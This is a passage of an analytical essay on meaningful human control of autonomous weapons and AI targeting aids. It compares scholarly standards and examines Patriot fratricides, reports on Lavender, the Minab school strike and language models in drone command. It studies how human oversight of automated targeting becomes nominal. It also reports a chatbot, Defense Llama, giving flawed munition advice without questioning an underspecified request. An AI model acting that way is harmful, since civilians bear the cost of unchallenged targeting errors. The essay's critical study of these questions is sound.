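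The theory fits the bomb-planter better than it fits Sparrow's case, in which nobody shared the aim of killing men who were surrendering. Joint blame would have to rest on omissions, which Miller allows for, such as failing to test the weapon properly or to restrict where it could fly. But giving people new job descriptions would not make it fair to blame an analyst who had no time to check the software's output, or a commander who had no way of knowing what a weapon might do. Closing the gap therefore requires people with enough knowledge and influence to be fairly blamed for a failure, and demands for human control are attempts to specify how much is enough.

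### How the phrase reached Geneva

Article 36, a British campaign group, takes its name from the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. According to Horowitz and Scharre, it was the first to use the phrase "meaningful human control", in a 2013 paper on British policy. The paper set three requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and others who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, why any specific object is a suggested target, and what the weapon will do there, both immediately and in the longer term.
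- **Action.** A person has to take a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Meaningful human control emerged as a major theme of the CCW's first expert meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014. DiNapoli traces the phrase, as an international principle, to a briefing paper that Article 36 wrote for that meeting. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that it interested governments with little enthusiasm for a ban because diplomats can understand it without technical knowledge, and because it is ambiguous enough for governments with opposing views to use. It also let them set aside the question of what an autonomous weapon is and ask how much control people should have over weapons in general. By 2019 the states in the talks had agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use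 lethal force, but not on how much control that requires.

Supporters of the phrase also disagreed about how it relates to existing law. According to Horowitz and Scharre, some saw meaningful human control as a way to ensure that attackers obey the law of armed conflict, while others saw it as a separate requirement, which a weapon could fail even if all its attacks were lawful.

DiNapoli, who belongs to the second group, gives the example of an autonomous Reaper drone that follows enemy fighters through a crowded street, waits until they turn into a quieter one, and fires, killing the fighters and a number of civilians. One block later there would have been no civilians nearby. He treats the attack as lawful but thinks a person might have held fire. The example is less clear than he suggests, since the duty to take precautions extends to the timing of an attack. If waiting would have brought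 no military disadvantage, a lawyer could argue that the attack broke existing law. The example supports an additional requirement only if waiting would have brought a real military disadvantage that a merciful commander might have accepted anyway.

### Three elements, or more

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition the phrase risked becoming "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". To find a definition, they looked at how people already control weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, but is clearly in control. By contrast, suppose that someone sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, and that each press fires a weapon. A human has fired it, but without knowing anything about the target or the consequences. From such comparisons they derived three elements:

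1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have sufficient information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and armed forces have trained its operators, so as to ensure effective control over its use.

Meaningful human control doesn't require any one person to know everything about an attack. If one person chooses the target and another releases the bomb, each is responsible for their own part. It also doesn't require anyone to be able to stop the weapon after launch.

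The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, had asked for much more in 2014. It wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", enough time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody has ever had such control over most weapons. Commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target area since at least the catapult, and a stone can't be called back once it is thrown.

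Their objection shows that the Committee's standard would rule out many weapons that nobody is trying to ban. But a definition based on current practice would permit nearly everything armed forces already do. Horowitz and Scharre favour starting from current practice partly because states are unlikely to adopt a definition that outlaws their existing arsenals. That is a good reason to expect such a definition to succeed in negotiations, but it doesn't show that the standard is right.

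### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control with two conditions. The account does not start from what an operator is doing at the moment of attack.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. If a bus driving onto the bridge would give those people a decisive reason to stop an attack, the attack should stop when the bus arrives. A laser-guided bomb cannot detect the bus, but an operator who is watching can move the beam, so the bomb and the operator together can satisfy tracking.

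**Tracing** requires that the outcome can always be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately blame them for its effects.

A weapon can satisfy either condition without the other. Investigators can trace a landmine to the soldier who laid it, but the mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. A future weapon might reliably hold fire whenever civilians appeared, and so track the right reasons, but be too complicated for anyone involved to understand well enough to be answerable when it failed.

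Tracing is meant to close Sparrow's responsibility gap, while tracking concerns whether the weapon does what responsible people would want. Neither requires a person to approve each attack, which makes the account easier to apply to fast defensive weapons. But tracking is difficult to verify. Testers would need to know which facts matter morally in situations they may not have thought of, and whether the weapon would respond to those facts.

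### Control that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the search for one formula for human control of all weapons. They first identify three roles for the human. As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the person makes it possible to assign criminal responsibility. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, rather than an artefact, makes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

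To decide how much control those roles need, they adapt a scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the program does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which of them to attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and engages targets | Supervises, and can override or abort |
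| 5 | Selects targets and attacks on the basis of mission goals | Nothing further after planning and activation |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules that take account of what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For instance, if a system only defends against incoming objects in a sufficiently predictable setting, then level 4 may be enough. Level 3 could be acceptable for an attack on a target that people chose during planning, if an operator confirms that nothing relevant has changed. It could also be acceptable against human targets in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming all make a weapon harder to predict, so they are reasons to keep to levels 1 and 2.

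Level 5 is ruled out unless limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of target can be reliably traced to a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini don't think the British Brimstone missile meets this condition when it searches for targets inside a box that an operator has drawn on a map. The operator believes there are valid targets in the box, but the missile picks them. An earlier Brimstone could work only this way, which was incompatible with the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missiles modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

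The main strength of this proposal is that the stricter levels apply by default to any new weapon that no treaty mentions, until states agree otherwise. This default is also the main obstacle to the proposal's adoption, because a state that already owns a level 5 weapon would need other states' consent to keep using it as designed.

### The American standard

Since 2012, the United States has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of "meaningful human control" in its directive on autonomous weapons. The directive does not set a level, but it lists measures that support judgment, including realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, interfaces that trained operators can understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits, protection against tampering, and training.

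American officials have resisted the word "control" for years. DiNapoli notes that a 2018 US working paper repeatedly treats it as "manual control", as if someone had to steer the weapon by hand. In 2024 the United States told the UN that the key issue was whether machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders" and operators. DiNapoli questions how a state could ensure that without control, and concludes that the United States already follows something very like the standard it rejects.

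He is right about much of American practice, but judgment and control are not equivalent. A commander can exercise judgment once, before launch, and then have no influence over what the weapon does. The other accounts disagree about whether that still counts as control, and the American wording makes an answer unnecessary.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists often describe control in terms of a loop, meaning a cycle of decision and action. Seumas Miller defines three arrangements. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot use lethal force unless a person decides that it should. With a human *on* the loop, it can use force without such a decision, but a person can override it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. Miller would prohibit the last kind of weapon. He prefers a human in the loop wherever that works militarily, and would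 accept one on the loop under restrictive conditions.

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop evaluating AI in these terms. He has four objections.

One problem with the term "in the loop" is that people can choose which process it refers to. A driver who uses adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance. The US Air Force plans to have pilots direct uncrewed "wingman" aircraft by calling plays, like a coach. If a pilot calls a play and leaves the aircraft to carry it out, officials could honestly say that the pilot is in the loop or that the pilot isn't.

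He also complains that the scheme sets no standard for what the human contributes. Under it, a person is equally in the loop whether they understand the attack or just press a button whenever a light comes on. Seumas Miller's own analysis lends this some support, because Miller has to distinguish three cases that all count as "on the loop". In the first, the supervisor has time to make an informed judgment about each target. In the second, a mass attack, the supervisor can stop the whole process but can't assess each target. In the third, there is a single attacker, and the supervisor has a physical means of overriding the weapon but too little time to use it sensibly.

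The third objection is that the loop directs attention to the operator and away from decisions made earlier. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody who developed or deployed it is known to have faced consequences.

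Finally, DiNapoli thinks the metaphor puts the machine at the centre and defines people's position in relation to it. This point is mostly about emphasis and adds little to the other three.

### DiNapoli's baseline test

In place of the loop, DiNapoli proposes that human control of a system is generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". How much a person must understand depends on their job. A soldier who fires a mortar has to know how to use it but doesn't need to know Newtonian physics, although an army should not issue a mortar whose developers don't know how it works. He applies this to an analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. She shapes the list by wording her request carefully, but if the platform's developers don't understand how it produces its output, she has only the illusion of control.

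People can control a weapon in three phases: as designers and testers, as operators, and as supervisors. If they are less involved in one phase, they need to be more involved in another. A supervisor does not have to control each result. DiNapoli compares supervising a drone swarm to making popcorn in a microwave, where nobody controls the individual kernels but anyone can stop the machine when they start to burn. The Red Cross has been less confident that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control once a weapon is selecting and attacking targets by itself.

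The test is broader than the American directive on autonomous weapons because it would also apply to software that finds targets. At a US Army demonstration in 2020, one system combined data from many sources, another recognised threats and generated coordinates, and a third matched targets with weapons. The directive covered none of these systems because none was a weapon.

DiNapoli argues that once a state has ensured meaningful control, accountability follows. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat and it kills a civilian. If many men in the area wore blue hats, the fault lies mainly with those who wrote the order. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the fault may lie with its designers and testers. If the drone could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, those who trained its operators may be at fault. This is a useful answer to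 Sparrow because it replaces a puzzle about machine choice with an ordinary investigation. That investigation requires records good enough to show what went wrong, and DiNapoli concedes that the cause may be hard to determine in practice.

### Is "meaningful" too vague?

The baseline test is short because DiNapoli thinks a detailed standard would be less useful, but it leaves open how well someone must understand a system and how much they must be able to shape. The United States has objected that such an ambiguous standard would further obscure the challenges of autonomous weapons. In an article responding to that ambiguity, Major Matthew Miller tries to make the standard workable through command responsibility, the doctrine under which commanders answer for what their subordinates do.

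Holland Michel has suggested the term "mindful" control instead, and Drinkall has suggested "meaningful human deliberation". Both terms focus on a person's thinking, which helps to exclude someone who merely presses a button when a light comes on. But neither settles how mindful a person must be or how long they must deliberate, so both are still vague, though about something more relevant.

Defenders reply that the law of war is full of vague standards. Attackers must take "all feasible precautions", for example, but nobody has ever listed them all. DiNapoli compares meaningful control to the "reasonable person" in negligence law, a general standard that has adapted to new technology. Vagueness also helped diplomacy, because governments that could not agree on a definition of autonomous weapons could still keep discussing control. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this "constructive ambiguity"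 among the reasons for the phrase's success.

The comparison with negligence is only partly convincing. The "reasonable person" standard acquired a definite meaning because courts applied it to thousands of cases and published their reasons. Courts rarely examine individual military strikes, and armed forces keep most of the relevant facts secret. Without a similar body of decisions, "meaningful" could stay as vague as it was in 2013. Ambiguity that helps states begin negotiating may later let them sign a text they interpret in incompatible ways.

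### The accounts applied to a radar-hunting munition

The Harpy shows how much the choice of account matters. The verdicts below come from applying each account's stated requirements to the wide and narrow searches described earlier, assuming that reconnaissance has already found the one radar in the narrow search and that nobody can recall the munition after launch.

| Account | Wide search for any listed radar | Narrow search for one known radar |
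|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Fails: planners lack information about the specific object | Passes, if planners know what is around the radar |
| Committee for Robot Arms Control | Fails: no full awareness and no way to abort | Fails, for the same reasons |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes only where planners can be confident that any matching radar is a lawful target | Passes |
| Tracking and tracing | Satisfies tracing, but fails tracking where civilians may be near a radar | Passes while the surroundings stay as planners found them |
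| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails: level 5, made worse by loitering | Borderline: passes only if the target is in effect a person's choice |
| US judgment standard | Permissible after senior review | Permissible, perhaps without that review |
| Loop scheme | Out of the loop | Out of the loop |
| DiNapoli | Arguable: planners shape the search but not the choice of radar | Probably passes |

The loop scheme gives both missions the same label, although the expected number of matching radars differed by a factor of about 86 in the earlier example, which is a point in DiNapoli's favour. His own test separates the missions better, but it sets no threshold for how narrow a search must be.

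Several disagreements are about *when* people must have control. Suppose planners send the Harpy over a desert where they have good reason to believe there are no civilians. Two hours later, the enemy drives a mobile radar to a village school at the edge of the search area and switches it on. Horowitz and Scharre's test is whether the planners had enough information when they made their decision, and the planners may well have had it. Tracking requires the munition to respond to the school when it dives, which it cannot do. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise the same danger with the Harpy NG, a newer version, as one of their reasons for being strict about loitering. The difference between these tests would rarely matter for a missile that flies for two minutes.

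Sparrow would presumably treat the Harpy like other long-range weapons and hold the commander responsible, because it follows a fixed list and has no ends of its own. Yet he also objects to anti-personnel mines, because armies that use them leave it to accident who dies, and nobody takes responsibility for that choice. A planner who sends a Harpy on a wide search does not decide which radar crew will die either. If the objection to mines is sound, it may apply to some simple autonomous weapons, long before machines are intelligent enough to create the responsibility gap that Sparrow mainly had in mind.

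Designers might avoid most of these problems by adding a radio link that lets a human override the weapon. Seumas Miller finds it very hard to see why anyone would choose to build a weapon that a human cannot override. Sparrow had already given one reason, which is that an enemy can jam the link. A weapon that attacks air defences is especially likely to meet jamming. Where the link survives, an operator could approve or reject each dive, which would raise human control over the Harpy from level 5 to level 3. But if the operator's screen shows only that a signal has matched the list, approving the attack is not very different from pressing a button when a light comes on.

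## When human approval is only nominal

Control is nominal when a person formally approves an attack but lacks the time, the information or the independence to decide otherwise. More time would help someone who has ten seconds to approve a target, but it would not help an analyst whose only photograph of the site is seven years old. A junior officer with enough time and good photographs may still approve every target because superiors expect it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can also undermine independence, even without pressure from superiors.

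Nominal approval is rarely visible in records, because it can leave the same log entry as careful approval. Most of the evidence comes from experiments and from investigations after something has gone wrong.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and either recommends which to shoot or fires automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. In March one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. In April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

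The software had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for that class were too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The battery's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was not fully working, and poor communications kept the crew from getting a fuller picture from other units. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had also weakened their independence. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

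Such a protocol makes sense against a barrage of missiles, when hesitation could be fatal. In Iraq, however, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. That would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be false even though the software was almost always right about aircraft. An operator who trusted an alarm because of that record would overestimate the chance that it was real.

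### Measuring automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simplified version of the Patriot crew's task of identifying aircraft. Each person first answered unaided, then received a recommendation from a "team member" and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, how much testing and training it was said to have had, and whether its advice was correct. A control group received no advice.

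Because people answered before they saw the advice, the researchers could separate two opposite mistakes. Giving up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation shows automation bias, while keeping a wrong answer despite a correct recommendation from an AI may show algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to rely on machines.

People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected the results. An army that gives its operators a short introductory course on AI might leave them with just enough knowledge to trust it too much. The researchers did not assign people's knowledge at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the pattern.

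Horowitz and Kahn deliberately chose members of the public, whose answers would not reflect professional training, and wrong answers put no lives at risk. The experiment may also understate the bias in one respect, because participants had to give their own answer before seeing a recommendation, whereas a targeting screen may show the recommendation from the start.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

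Lavender is Israeli software that helped to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of it in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a recommendation, mainly to check that the target was a man. This check would miss nearly all the mistakes, since a man with no connection to Hamas would pass it.

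The Israeli military disputes this. The Cove recounts that the military acknowledged Lavender exists but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", rejected the reported figures as baseless and said its systems help human analysts and don't replace them. If so, the real review took place outside the officers' 20 seconds. The military has not published records that would let outsiders check.

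If the officers' figures are right, one person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At ten minutes each, the list would take about 6,200 hours, which twenty people could finish in eight weeks. Ten minutes might still be far too short for a decision to kill someone, but on these figures the army could have spent more than 20 seconds on each name and chose not to.

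### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Maven lets staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, and reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarise documents.

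The average time available for each target is

t = k × T / N

where k is the number of approval teams working at once, T the length of the period and N the number of targets. Nobody has published k, so the last column below assumes ten teams that work without pause.

| Period | Targets | One target every | Time for each with ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
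| Remaining 29 days of the first month | 12,000 | 3.5 minutes | 35 minutes |
| If reviewers of the first 1,000 had 48 hours beforehand | 1,000 | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes |

These averages don't establish how long anyone looked at a given target. Many of the first targets were fixed sites that analysts had prepared long before the war. Albergotti's sources say that human reviewers would normally look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Fourteen minutes might be enough to confirm that nothing has changed at an air base that staff have watched for years. It is very little time for a target that software found that morning, because the same team would have to confirm what it is, estimate the harm to civilians and get legal advice.

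The slower pace later in the month is not necessarily reassuring, because as a force works through its prepared list, more of its targets are likely to be new ones that need longer checks. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, calls the time operators have for review "exceedingly small" and expects mistakes as a result.

### The school at Minab

The best-known mistake happened on the first day, at a site that had been on file for years. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, three missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, in rapid succession. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 teachers.

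In 2013 the school and a Revolutionary Guard base shared a compound. In 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note. The note never reached commanders because the analyst's software had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

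Officials may have had a last chance to correct it. Three sources told CNN that the platform staff use to develop targets had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". If so, the approvers were warned that their information was poor and went ahead anyway.

The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack on the school "correlated" with an American strike. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission asked to meet American officials but received no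 reply.

*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), published on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes more of the mission's reasoning. The mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had gone astray and concluded that the attackers had aimed at the school building, which means that the missiles' guidance had worked and the error was in the choice of aim point. It called the failure to identify the building as a school "beyond mere negligence" and found recklessness, which was enough for it to classify the strike as the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

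None of this establishes that an AI chose the school. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) calls it "increasingly certain" that Claude, as part of Maven, identified the school as a target, but it cites only a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline begins "AI got the blame". Albergotti's sources are unnamed former officers and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. They blame the human analysts who compiled the list. Some may have an interest in defending the software, but their account fits the evidence about the old database better.

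| Claim about the war | Basis | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American forces used AI to help with targeting | Public statements by Admiral Cooper and other officials | Established |
| The United States hit the school | UN mission; Cooper's testimony | Found by the UN, not formally accepted by Washington |
| Outdated data led to the strike | Press accounts of the military inquiry; the UN mission treats it as the likeliest explanation | Widely reported, but the inquiry is unpublished |
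| Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day | Press reports that The Decoder summarises | Reported only |
| Claude or Maven picked out the school | Küsters and Conradie; Albergotti's sources disagree | Disputed, with no official finding |

Minab suggests that several reviews can add almost nothing when every reviewer relies on the same outdated entry. A language model that summarised that entry would have made it easier to read but repeated the error. Minab is poor evidence for automation bias in the narrow sense, because it isn't clear that any algorithm recommended the target.

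### When advice amounts to a decision

Defenders of Lavender and Maven can object that these systems don't belong in a debate about autonomous weapons. Both are decision-support systems, and neither releases a weapon. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

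People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, mistaking it for an attacking fighter, and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. More trust in the computers might have saved everyone on board. Albergotti similarly argues that AI could have prevented the strike at Minab, since even an internet search would have turned up the school.

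The objection is right about the definitions, but the moral difference between advising and deciding depends on what the person receiving the advice does with it. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets and an officer approves them all, and would have approved any other 1,000 just as readily. Removing the officer would not change who is attacked, so the program's officially advisory role is, in De Landa's terms, executive in practice.

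A high approval rate doesn't prove that this has happened, because a careful officer with an excellent adviser would also approve nearly everything. What matters is how many of the bad recommendations the officer stops. The expected number of wrongful attacks is

W = N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of recommendations, e the share that are wrong and c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches. Take 1,000 recommendations of which 2 percent are wrong, and assume that reviewers never reject a good one. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of the errors approves 982 targets and lets through two wrongful attacks. One who catches 5 percent approves 999 and lets through 19. Their approval rates, 98.2 and 99.9 percent, look almost the same. To tell them apart, an army could plant recommendations that it knows to be wrong during exercises, much as airports insert images of fictional weapons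 to test the people who screen luggage.

The same formula helps assess the argument that people make mistakes too. If software halves the error rate but lets a force attack ten times as many targets, wrongful attacks rise fivefold unless reviewers catch more of them. The software can therefore have a lower error rate per strike while civilian deaths rise.

It also matters whether the human or the machine is more accurate. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, and below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are old and cover object recognition, not whole targeting decisions. But an analyst who always deferred to that software would have seen their accuracy fall from 84 percent to roughly 60. When the machine is more accurate, deferring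 to it is usually sensible, but then the people who built it and set its criteria have made most of the decision, and they should get most of the blame for its errors. The scholar Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human is blamed instead, despite having barely controlled the system.

A system in which an officer approves everything still differs somewhat from an autonomous weapon such as the Harpy. The officer could refuse tomorrow, slow down or ask for a better photograph, and commanders could order all three without redesigning anything. Nobody can intervene in these ways once a Harpy is circling. Küsters and Conradie reach a similar conclusion. They think the United States and Israel both nominally meet the requirement for a human in the loop, and they blame the requirement's failure mainly on incentives and institutions, which governments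 can change.

### Making people check

The Cove proposes procedures for Australian units that receive recommendations from AI. In one, the operator reads out the target, the software's confidence score, the model's name and the origin of its data, and the commander must acknowledge each before approving. Another requires a second officer's agreement for riskier strikes. A third gives the legal officer five questions to ask, starting with whether evidence that doesn't come from the AI shows the target is lawful. These are drafts for units to try out, and there could be too little time to follow them properly. The essay's opening scenario gives the lawyer 30 seconds, which leaves six seconds for each question and its answer.

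Experiments outside the military offer some guidance on which of these might work. In *To Trust or to Think?*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose substitutes for ingredients in meals, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These obstacles reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. This suggests operators under pressure will look for ways around these obstacles.

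The evidence that a second reviewer helps is weaker. In flight-simulation experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, published in 2000, two-person crews made about as many automation errors as people working alone. In a separate experiment, making people answerable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced such errors. A second officer who reads the same screen may therefore add little, but one with a different source of information could have caught the error at Minab.

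Some targeting experts want software to provide that second source. According to The Decoder, it would automatically compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Central Command has tightened its procedures since the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The reported alerts at Minab suggest that a warning is not enough if staff can dismiss it, so a stronger design would block approval until someone had resolved the mismatch and recorded how. The delay need not be prohibitive, since a ten-minute check on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, which seven teams could complete within 24 hours.

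## What a language model can do in a weapon system

In the Iran war, Claude summarised documents for people planning strikes. A language model could do three other jobs in a weapon system: translate an operator's words into commands for drones, plan and coordinate the work of several machines, or run on board a weapon, interpret the scene and decide whether to attack. The jobs differ in how directly a model's mistake can change what a force attacks, and armed forces have made much more progress on some than on others.

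### Translating orders into commands

A drone's autopilot accepts commands in a fixed format, such as coordinates and a speed. Operators usually enter these through a screen or a controller, and most drones need at least one trained person each. A language model can fill in the format instead:

1. If the operator speaks, a speech recogniser turns the order into text.
2. The model receives the text, together with a description of each vehicle and the commands it accepts.
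3. The model writes out commands in the required format.
4. Ordinary software checks that the commands are valid and passes them to the autopilots, which do the flying or driving.

In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that lets people command drones in plain language. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), calls for a system that accepts voice, text and touch. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants people to give commands "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", without menus or programming.

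Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) includes sample orders from the guidance for companies. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which names the vehicles and a standard formation and leaves little to interpret. Another tells vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A program can draw Line Bravo on a map, but something has to determine what counts as a threat, and the order doesn't specify what the vehicles should do when one crosses. Translating a vague order therefore involves some interpretation, even if nobody intends the model to influence the choice of targets.

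Some of those involved want to limit language models to translating orders. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. The Decoder reports that several defence officials want the same limit on generative AI in weapons generally. Anthropic also submitted a proposal for the drone swarm contest, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

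This use of language models has reached testing. The Pentagon said on 19 November 2026 that the programme had advanced, but Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) notes that the results will become public only when the challenge ends. Voice control may be the hardest part, because speech recognition has lagged behind text processing and battlefields are loud. Soldiers would also value it most, since they want to keep their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. The company Primordial told Breaking Defense that it had already field-tested voice-operated drones with Army special operators.

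Broad orders don't always require a language model. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to an uncrewed Anduril aircraft in October 2026. A short menu of preset commands could be enough for such directives, and it would leave less room for misunderstanding.

### Summarising intelligence and proposing targets

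When an analyst uses a language model as an assistant, software first searches databases for reports and images relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes a summary, a ranked list or a recommendation, and a person decides what to do with it. The search may miss a crucial report, or the model may write something that the documents don't support.

In an extract from *These Strange New Minds* (2025) on Literary Hub, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield describes marketing videos from Palantir, the company behind Maven, in which a language model answers questions about the types and movements of enemy troops. The user can also type an order to send an MQ-9 surveillance drone to film an area, so one program summarises intelligence and translates commands. Anduril and OpenAI announced a similar plan in December 2024. An Anduril spokesperson told Defense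 One (2024) that OpenAI's model would help turn battlefield data into something operators and analysts could use.

Armed forces have used language models this way, as with Claude in the Iran war, but there is less evidence that anyone relies on them to choose munitions. In 2024 the contractor Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama 3.0 into a military chatbot called Defense Llama. Scale AI advertised it with a sample question about which satellite-guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimising collateral damage. The sample answer gave three options, ranging from 500 to 2,000 pounds.

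Munitions experts told The Intercept that the answer was useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb-disposal technician, found that it named the wrong variant of one warhead and included a 500-pound penetrating bomb, which the United States does not have. The user's request for that family of bombs had also ruled out the weapons that planners generally choose to limit civilian harm. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that anyone who suggested using such a tool for these decisions would be "laughed out of the room".

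Scale AI replied that a hypothetical example on a website did not represent what the finished product would produce. That is fair, and two years later a newer model might well answer correctly about the bombs. The more lasting problem is that, in the example, Defense Llama answered a bad question without challenging it. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs Armament Research Services, pointed out that the question didn't say what the building was or where it stood. A specialist would have asked for those details, and a user who didn't know enough to mention them would also be the least likely to notice errors in the answer. Scale AI did not tell The Intercept whether military customers were using Defense Llama in this way.

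### Planning and coordinating several machines

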